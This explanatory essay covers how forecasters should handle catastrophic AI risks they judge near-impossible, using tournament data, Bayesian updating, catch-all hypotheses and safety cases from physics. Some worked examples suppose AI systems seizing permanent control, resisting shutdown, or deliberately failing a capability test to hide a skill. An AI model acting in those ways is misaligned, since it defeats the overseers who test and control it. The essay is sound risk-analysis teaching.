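# How forecasters should treat catastrophic AI risks they have dismissed as implausible

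## What it means to dismiss a catastrophic risk

Governments, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have to decide which dangers from AI to prepare for. Some of the possible dangers are unprecedented and extreme, up to human extinction. People who judge such an outcome implausible often give it a probability at or near zero, or leave it off their list of risks, and then do no further work on it. The outcome is then a *dismissed hypothesis*. Many dismissals are sound, since nobody can investigate every imaginable disaster. Others rest on a reason that was weak from the start or that later events have undermined, and people who no longer examine the risk will not notice the problem.

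### Forecasts and forecasters

A probability forecast states the chance that a precisely worded event will happen by a given date, such as a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Forecasters sometimes express the same belief as *odds*, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32. A *prior* is the probability someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A *near-zero estimate* is a probability above zero but below 1%.

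Forecasters earn trust through *calibration*, the match between their stated probabilities and how often those events happen. A meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them.

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends putting numbers on the end of humanity, which many people consider false precision. Karger argues that policy debates about AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and that stating a number lets other people see that assumption and dispute it. Karger also concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". *Elicitation* is how researchers ask people for their probabilities.

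Most probability estimates for these risks come from two groups. *Superforecasters* are generalists who have forecast accurately in tournaments, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. *Domain experts* specialize in the subject of the forecast and may or may not have a forecasting record. Neither background fully prepares someone to estimate catastrophic AI risk. Superforecasters earned their record on fairly ordinary events, and a specialist who builds AI systems has no particular knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one.

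### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events. Extinction is the narrowest of these. An *existential catastrophe* also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) adds certain dystopias. If AI systems held permanent control and people lived on without any say over their future, that could be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

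*Global catastrophe* has no agreed definition. The review cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute also uses 10%, but requires the deaths to fall within five years. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history meets this definition, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades to do so. The institute defines extinction as any fall in the population below 5,000, which would mean the death of 99.99994% of 8 billion people.

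Other researchers use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance to catastrophic harm from AI within five years if developers add no further safeguards, but "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question about events that kill as few as 50 people. Forecasters who give 10% to one of these questions do not necessarily disagree with those who give 0.4% to extinction.

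### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known collection of low estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

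| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants stopped revising these numbers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, most kept their answers, according to Astral Codex Ten.

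Only the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100, 0.38%, is near zero. Their estimate for global catastrophe is 2.13%. Anyone who cites the smaller number to dismiss catastrophic AI risk in general is dismissing more than the superforecasters did.

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 is 200 times as high. Some of that gap may come from who took part. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives extinction risk a lot of attention. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the expert median may overstate how worried AI specialists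 in general were.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports on a later, much larger survey, published by the research group AI Impacts in September 2026. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, and only about 10% of those invited replied. The survey question also covered outcomes that the tournament's extinction question excluded, so the difference between the tournament's 3% and the survey's 10% does not measure a change of opinion about a single event.

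Individual experts' estimates vary even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. In Field's survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because some experts gave low estimates without ever examining the hypothesis, or because worry leads people to read about AI safety. We cannot separate these explanations using a survey taken at one moment.

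### Four forms of dismissal

A report that "experts consider this implausible" can describe four quite different situations.

Seven of the 163 participants, six of them superforecasters, entered exactly zero on the tournament's question about AI-caused extinction by 2100. Taken literally, a zero expresses complete certainty, and no evidence can raise it, because revising a probability means multiplying the old value, and zero times anything is zero. The seven may well have meant "too small to bother writing down". The remedy is to ask them what they meant and get a positive number from them before anyone considers new evidence.

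An estimate near zero can still be revised, and it becomes a dismissal only when people round it down to zero and stop checking it. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for AI-caused extinction by 2030, or one in a million, is low enough that people might treat it that way. The tournament's participants generally did not dismiss AI risk. The institute asked them in three ways, before and after the tournament, how they would divide money or researchers among the risks. Hadshar reports that AI got the largest share every time, except when the superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion at the end and put nuclear risk first. A low probability can still justify a large share, because a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts, in expectation, to about 30 million deaths.

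A low estimate can also depend on a large assumption. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume that AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070. If forecasters ignore a risk they put near zero, they therefore need to write down what the estimate assumes and set a date to review it.

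Forecasters who exclude a risk by a rule or threshold do so without estimating its probability. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to predictions of AI-caused extinction because scientific claims must be falsifiable. That is a reasonable demand on people who present their predictions as science. But if a risk team required falsifiability for every risk on its list, it would exclude AI-caused extinction however probable that was, because the decisive test is the event itself. A rule that admits only harms with a documented precedent would do the same. New evidence about AI would not correct either exclusion, because there is no estimate for it to change. Someone has to check whether the risks the rule excludes are improbable or merely hard to test.

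Omission is the hardest form of dismissal to detect. The tournament's AI risk questions covered the death of 10% of humanity and a fall in the population below 5,000. Nobody gave a probability for a future in which AI systems take control permanently and most people survive, although the AI Impacts survey includes that kind of outcome. The tournament probably left it out because deaths are easier to define and count than a loss of control. No participant had to argue that the outcome was improbable, so a reviewer has no argument to test. Writing new *threat models* (accounts of how a harm could come about) helps people find omitted risks, and forecasters can reserve some probability as a *catch-all* for "something not on the list".

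### Why survival is weak evidence

Meteorologists who dismiss rain too readily can learn from their mistakes when it rains. Forecasters can't learn this way about extinction, because it happens at most once and would leave nobody to score the forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback on accuracy as a central difficulty of the field and recommends that forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before attempting real ones.

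Suppose that humanity reaches the year 2100 and AI has not destroyed it. Astral Codex Ten asks who was then right, the people who said 0.4% or the people who said 3%, and answers that survival would hardly help to decide. A short calculation shows how little. Someone who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%, and someone who gave extinction 3% gave survival 97%. The *likelihood ratio* tells how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

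99.62 ÷ 97 ≈ 1.027

An observer who starts with 50% confidence in each forecast would have 50.7% confidence in the lower one after about 78 years of survival. It would take about 86 separate worlds, all surviving that long, to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. The medians for 2030 are even harder to separate, because survival to that date is only about 1.0002 times as probable on the superforecasters' number as on the experts'.

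Ordinary scoring makes the problem worse. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.000014, and a forecast of exactly zero scores 0. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives to score them, so a forecaster who dismissed the risk outright gets the best score whenever scoring is possible.

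For its long-run questions the tournament used a substitute, *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' answers and which organisers can compute within days. People who scored well also gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. But this is weak support for trusting the lower number, because a good score shows knowledge of other people's opinions. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting fellow superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together.

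Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, without feedback on whose forecasts were right, left both camps roughly where they had started. They suspect that people look for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. This may apply to both camps, since the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions that had resolved, but nobody yet knows whether accuracy over three years carries over to eighty.

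Time alone will not expose a bad dismissal, so someone has to look for it. The reviewer first identifies which of the four forms the dismissal takes, because evidence has no effect on a probability of exactly zero or on an excluded hypothesis. If the dismissal rests on an argument, the reviewer then examines whether it holds and how likely it is to contain a mistake. The reviewer can also check how often comparable low estimates have turned out wrong. After that, the reviewer can ask forecasters again and have them name *indicators*, observable events that they agree in advance would be grounds for revisiting the estimate. The decision comes last, and it may well be to leave the hypothesis dismissed.

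## Why zero cannot be revised, and how fast a small probability can move

Forecasters who want to revise a probability consistently use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, illustrates the rule with a factory. A new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1% are defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. Someone picks a can opener at random from the day's output and finds that it is defective. The odds that it came from the old machine were 1 to 5 before this discovery. A can opener from the old machine is three times as likely to be defective, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%.

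Now suppose that one machine filled a whole crate, and that an inspector puts the chance that it was the old machine, which is supposed to have been idle for months, at one in a million. Each defective can opener multiplies the odds that it was the old machine by 3. After eight defective can openers in a row, the probability is only 0.65%. After nine it is 1.9%, and after thirteen it is 61%. A colleague who is certain that the old machine was idle starts with odds of zero, which stay at zero even after a thousand defective can openers.

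### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought this kind of certainty unreasonable. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he notes that the usual Bayesian theory allows a prior of zero, and proposes adding a requirement that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, nobody should give any of them a probability of zero. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*).

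Cromwell's rule exempts only matters of logic. Someone who has accurately calculated the millionth digit of π, for example, may assign zero probability to the other nine digits. AI-caused extinction may be very improbable, but it involves no contradiction, so the seven tournament participants who entered zero for it broke the rule if they meant the number literally. They also could not have reached zero by weighing evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that moving to 0 or 1 from any probability in between would take infinitely strong evidence.

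An assumption can also contain a hidden zero probability. Lindley imagines a scientist who is sure that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. Even after 100 zeros in a row, the scientist gives a 50% chance that the next digit will be a one. The scientist has not called any particular sequence impossible, but has given zero probability to the coin being biased. Similarly, an AI forecaster might put catastrophe at 0.1% while assuming that operators will always be able to shut a system down. That forecaster would have to attribute every failed shutdown to bad luck.

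Allowing for a biased coin handles the 100 zeros but not a sequence that strictly alternates between ones and zeros. Half the entries are ones, so the scientist still gives the next entry about a 50% chance of being a one, although the pattern is obvious. Each time the scientist enlarges the model to handle one pattern, it still excludes another. Lindley advises working with a simple model, giving it a probability near one rather than exactly one, and being prepared to abandon it when the data look wrong.

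Disagreements are also harder to settle when one side holds a zero. If two scientists both give some probability to each of two theories, they can look for an experiment whose result is much more probable on one theory than on the other. Lindley notes that this is pointless if one of them has ruled a theory out with certainty, since no result could change that scientist's mind. (A single zero can also distort the average of a group's forecasts.)

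### How much evidence a small probability needs

A forecaster who writes down one in a trillion instead of zero obeys Cromwell's rule, but the change makes almost no practical difference. The important question is how much evidence would raise the estimate to a level where somebody acts on it. The likelihood ratio that evidence needs is the odds at that level divided by the odds now. Moving from one in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999) to 1% (odds of 1 to 99) therefore takes a likelihood ratio of 999,999 ÷ 99 = 10,101.

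| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10,101 | 111,111 | 999,999 |
| One in 10,000 | 101 | 1,111 | 9,999 |
| One in 1,000 | 10.1 | 111 | 999 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, AI-caused extinction by 2100) | 2.6 | 29 | 262 |

A likelihood ratio of 10,101 is very hard to get from a single piece of evidence. The evidence can have a probability of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so its probability if the hypothesis is false must be below one in 10,000. That probability includes every mundane way the evidence could arise, such as a mislabelled file, a bug in the test or a hoax. If there is a 1% chance that a report like this one would appear even though the hypothesis is false, its likelihood ratio is at most 100, and it can raise a probability of one in a million to only about one in 10,000.

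"One in a thousand" and "one in a million" are very different forecasts, although people use both to mean "hardly ever". Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of AI systems that have a dangerous ability and 5% of those that do not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Someone who started at one in a thousand would go to 1.6%. Someone who started at one in a million would go to 0.0016% and probably ignore it, so no single test of this quality would lead them to reconsider. People who choose a number that low need a very strong reason for it, and have to allow for the chance that the reason is mistaken.

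Evidence can also lower the estimate. The same test gives a negative result for 20% of the systems with the ability and 95% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. The person who started at one in a thousand would drop to about one in 4,700. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a positive result has to be willing to lower it after a negative one.

### Several pieces of evidence

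Likelihood ratios multiply, so several modest findings can together raise a small probability much more than any one of them could alone. Four findings with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 10,000, which raises a probability of one in a million to about 1%. But this works only if one finding does not make another more probable, whether we assume that the hypothesis is true or that it is false.

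If four newspapers report a dangerous incident at an AI company and all rely on the same leaked memo, the first report might deserve a likelihood ratio of 10. Once it has appeared, the other three are likely to follow whether or not the memo is accurate, so each has a ratio close to 1. The combined ratio is therefore about 10, whereas treating the reports as independent and giving each a ratio of 10 would produce 10,000.

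*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) has an example we can use to calculate the loss. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. In a careful kitchen 1% of dishes carry it, and in a careless kitchen 20% do. The inspector orders five dishes and tests each with a strip, and all five test positive. Each positive result is 20 times as probable in a careless kitchen, so together they have a likelihood ratio of 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

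All five strips came from the inspector's own supply, however, and if something had contaminated it, every dish would test positive in any kitchen. Suppose the inspector had allowed for that from the start, and thought contamination equally likely whichever kind of kitchen this was. The likelihood ratio then falls as follows:

| Chance that the whole supply of strips is contaminated | Likelihood ratio of five positive results |
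|---|---|
| Zero | 3,200,000 |
| One in a million | 321 |
| One in 10,000 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 1.03 |

With a 1% chance of contamination, the five results provide almost no evidence about the kitchen. Even a one-in-a-million chance reduces their strength as evidence to a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. One strip from a different supplier would help a great deal, while more strips from the same supply would not help much.

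The same thing can happen when an AI company runs five evaluations that all use the same grading software. Before multiplying the results, a reviewer should ask what single fault could have produced all of them and how probable it is. Lindley remarks that scientists often assume independence without noticing, for instance when they ignore a colleague's paper while interpreting their own data.

### Hypotheses that nobody listed

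In Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, the inspector considers only two hypotheses until the five results are in. If the inspector started with 50% on each, Bayes' rule puts the careless kitchen at 99.99997% after those results. When the inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, contamination, it has no prior to multiply by a likelihood ratio. Because the probabilities of the first two already add up to 100%, the inspector has in effect given contamination zero.

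The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested leaving room for such cases by adding a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that every hypothesis on the list is false. Salmon explains it with the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Physicists could assume that the two theories were not both true, but they had no grounds to assume that either was, so they needed a third entry for "neither". Doctors are in the same position when they list the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a newly discovered disease gets its own entry, and the catch-all shrinks to "some other unknown disease".

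A catch-all is difficult to use in a calculation because updating it requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can know that about a hypothesis with no content. Shimony concluded that people should not give the catch-all a definite number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. They represent its probability by an unknown, *c*, and multiply the probability of every listed hypothesis by (1 − *c*). This factor cancels when we divide the probability of one listed hypothesis by that of another. A forecaster can therefore still say that one explanation is nine times as probable as another, but can call it 90% probable only by assuming that the list is complete.

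Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list, but it has no step for adding a new one. The philosopher John Earman called this the *problem of new theories*. In his picture, scientists "shave off" probability for each new theory from the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. Suppose a forecaster has 85.5% on A, 9.5% on B and 5% on the catch-all. If a new hypothesis enters at 2%, the catch-all drops to 3%, and A and B stay the same.

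Earman was not satisfied with this, because later theories can only be given the probability that is left. If our forecaster assigns 2% to one more discovery, only 1% remains for all future ones.

Each discovery is also a sign that the original list was poor, which is a reason to expect more surprises. But shaving off lowers the probability of further surprises every time.

The inspector has another problem, having thought of contamination only after seeing the five results. Wenmackers and Romeijn's answer is to work out what prior contamination would have deserved at the start, and then how probable the five results were if it was true. Contamination made the results certain, whereas a careless kitchen had only a 0.032% chance of producing them. If the three hypotheses deserved equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if it deserved only a hundredth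 of the careless kitchen's prior, it would still be 31 times as probable. The inspector was nearly certain that the kitchen was careless and now thinks this very unlikely, without having tested another dish.

The five positives were already a warning sign, because they were very improbable even in a careless kitchen. When the evidence is improbable on every listed hypothesis, it makes sense to look for a missing one. But Lindley points out that all data are unusual in some respect. A sequence with ones in exactly the prime-numbered places would astonish us, but we might find no reasonable alternative to chance. Surprising data support a new hypothesis only if it explains them and is fairly plausible itself.

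### Keeping the old ratios

Forecasters who had no catch-all for unlisted possibilities have to take the new hypothesis's probability from the old ones. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) argue in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the old probabilities should all shrink by the same factor.

Suppose a forecaster has 90% on A and 10% on B, and decides that a new rival, N, deserves 2%. That leaves 98% for the other two:

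A: 90% × 0.98 = 88.2%

B: 10% × 0.98 = 9.8%

N: 2%

A is still nine times as probable as B. If the forecaster later rules N out, ordinary updating divides the remaining probabilities by 0.98 and restores 90% and 10%. The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from this symmetry between adding a possibility and ruling it out.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from people's choices between bets. Two bets might pay different amounts depending on whether A or B is true, but the same amount if N is true. Someone who preferred the first bet before hearing of N has no obvious reason to switch afterwards, because N makes no difference to the comparison. They require that such preferences stay the same, and prove from this and the usual axioms of rational choice that the ratios between the old probabilities must stay fixed.

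They apply the same rule to possibilities that people had considered and given zero. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but did not conceive that the bowls could contribute to it. When people discover such a link, Bayes' rule cannot raise its probability from zero, so they have to replace the zero with a positive number themselves and scale the other probabilities down.

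### When the old ratio is wrong

Sometimes the new idea changes how we should compare A with B. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% on A, that an AI system lacks a dangerous skill, and 50% on B, that it has the skill. The system then fails a test of the skill. The forecaster believes that 99% of systems without the skill would fail, and that 11% of systems with it would also fail because the instructions are badly written. The odds of A to B are now 99 to 11, or 9 to 1, so A gets 90% and B gets 10%.

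A colleague then mentions that a system with the skill might recognise the test and fail on purpose, which the forecaster had never considered. The forecaster now thinks that 33% of systems with the skill would fail. The odds become 99 to 33, or 3 to 1, so A falls to 75% and B rises to 25%. Keeping the old ratio of 9 to 1 would be a mistake, because deliberate failure is one way for B to be true, not a third hypothesis that competes with A and B.

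Steele and Stefánsson give several counterexamples of this kind in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you, which makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship. Physicists' beliefs about light changed in a similar way when they heard of special relativity, which directly addressed whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

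Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that an old hypothesis was narrower than it seemed. In the AI example, B might have meant "the system has the skill and failed by accident". On that reading, the final probabilities are 75% for A, 8.3% for B and 16.7% for deliberate failure, so A is still nine times as probable as B. But the forecaster wanted to know whether the system has the skill, and the probability of that has risen from 10% to 25%. Steele and Stefánsson consider this kind of reply ad hoc. They also reject the suggestion that people first add the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something further, because they see nothing that would prompt the second step.

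Their cinema example shows that the ratio can change even when nobody adds a rival hypothesis. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you for the first time that the language could be easy or difficult, which only divides the old possibilities more finely. You think the cinema's owner would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more probable.

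Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay fixed when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of the rule is safer than a general one because it concerns competing hypotheses that each assign definite probabilities to the evidence. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes settling how the set of possibilities has changed before deciding how to extend the probabilities to it. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the new idea competes with every hypothesis on the list or is a new way for one of them to be true. In the second case, the forecaster should go back to the likelihoods and recalculate. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to discoveries that eliminate an old possibility.

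### How large the unknown should be

None of these rules determines the 2% given to N. If N had been given 0.1%, A would have been 89.9%, and if N had been given 20%, A would have been 72%, with the same ratio between A and B in both cases. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not supply the probability of the new event. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply priors either, which is true but does not help a forecaster who has to choose a number.

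It is equally unclear how much probability the catch-all should get. Wenmackers and Romeijn can leave the amount unspecified because they want to compare scientific theories with one another. But a government deciding whether to prepare for an AI catastrophe needs to know roughly how probable one is, including by routes nobody has described. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can even make sense of a catch-all, because people would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to know what remains after removing the ones they can name. But Steele and Stefánsson concede that people have beliefs about many things they cannot describe precisely.

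The most practical suggestion is to look at past surprises. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, report that the economists Grant and Quiggin base the probability of the catch-all on a person's past experience of overlooking things. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely that is. Steele and Stefánsson also observe that people seem to learn which situations tend to surprise them.

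Suppose a risk team reviews its last 40 serious incidents and finds that 10 happened in ways its threat models didn't include. If catastrophes resemble those incidents, the threat models cover about three quarters of the risk. If the listed routes to catastrophe have a total probability of 0.3%, the overall probability would then be about 0.4%. The comparison is weak because the team has seen many incidents but no catastrophes, and an unprecedented event may well be more likely to come by an unlisted route than those incidents were.

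When the record is too thin even for that, the team can work backwards from the probability at which it would start preparing. If that threshold is 1% and the listed routes add up to 0.3%, unlisted routes would have to make up 70% of the total risk for it to reach the threshold. The team still has to judge whether that share is believable, but this is a more definite question than how probable "something else" is.

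## Testing the argument behind the dismissal

People who put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million usually get that number from an argument that the catastrophe is impossible or extremely unlikely, rather than from counting cases. The number doesn't account for the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

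P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its reasoning holds. The second product covers the case where the reasoning fails. Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second product.

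A small chance of error in the argument hardly matters when the stated risk is 10%, but it does matter when the stated probability is so low that nearly any alternative would be higher. Even if the report's argument implies that the catastrophe is impossible, only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is zero. The overall probability, P(X), can still be well above zero because the argument may be wrong.

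### How often such arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations. The theory can be inadequate, as it was when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model that applies the theory can leave something out. People can also make mistakes in the calculations, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

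Ord and colleagues used retractions to roughly estimate P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also note that hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. They conclude that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

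These comparisons are loose, because a safety report on a famous experiment is checked far more thoroughly than an average medical paper. But an argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe often contains no calculation to check, and its "theory" is a view of how future technology, companies and governments will behave. One in 1,000 would be far too low an estimate of the error rate for an argument like that.

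### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

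That calculation has about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the bound.

In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed most planets, everyone able to consider the question would live on one that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

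Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found a different kind of error. A second group of physicists, Busza and colleagues, had calculated several bounds using assumptions of varying caution. They wrote that even the weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but by Kent's account the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version. Kent also stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. A risk "below one in 10,000" could be almost that high or practically zero, so a reviewer needs to know whether a figure is a bound or an estimate.

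The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was better built. Critics feared it would create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, one that didn't evaporate would probably also keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, stable, neutral black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

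Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second product in the formula would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

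### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists ruled out an earlier fear more convincingly. In 1942 Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. In a secret report the following year, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore estimated the fusion rate from the size of the nuclei, which exaggerated the danger. They found that even at that rate, the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory later measured the reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

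Bethe (1946), who had led the theory division at Los Alamos, explained the reasoning to the public. The air or water around a bomb reaches about 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. Water heated to that temperature would lose energy at least 10²⁶ times faster than the most probable reactions could replace it. Bethe's calculation relied on a theory that experiments had confirmed at the energies in question, and the stars provided weaker, additional evidence. Bethe still wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

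The safety margin in an argument for dismissing a risk matters as much as the theory behind it. In 1954 weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error by a factor of two to four was disastrous in that test, but it would make no difference if the safety margin were a factor of 10²⁶.

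Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that the calculated risk of global catastrophe was slightly under three in a million. The physics was excellent, but this figure was not based on it. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce the figure, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up.

Nobody has a comparably tested theory of what advanced AI systems will do, so people who dismiss AI catastrophe cannot rely on a margin of this kind. They have to allow explicitly for error in their argument.

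### A worked example for AI

Suppose an argument implies that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, and a reviewer is 99% confident that the argument is sound. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% when the argument fails, the calculation is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. The original one in a million contributes almost nothing. If the argument had implied one in a trillion, the answer would still be 1 in 2,000.

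| Confidence in the argument | Risk if the argument fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 99% | One in a million | One in a million |
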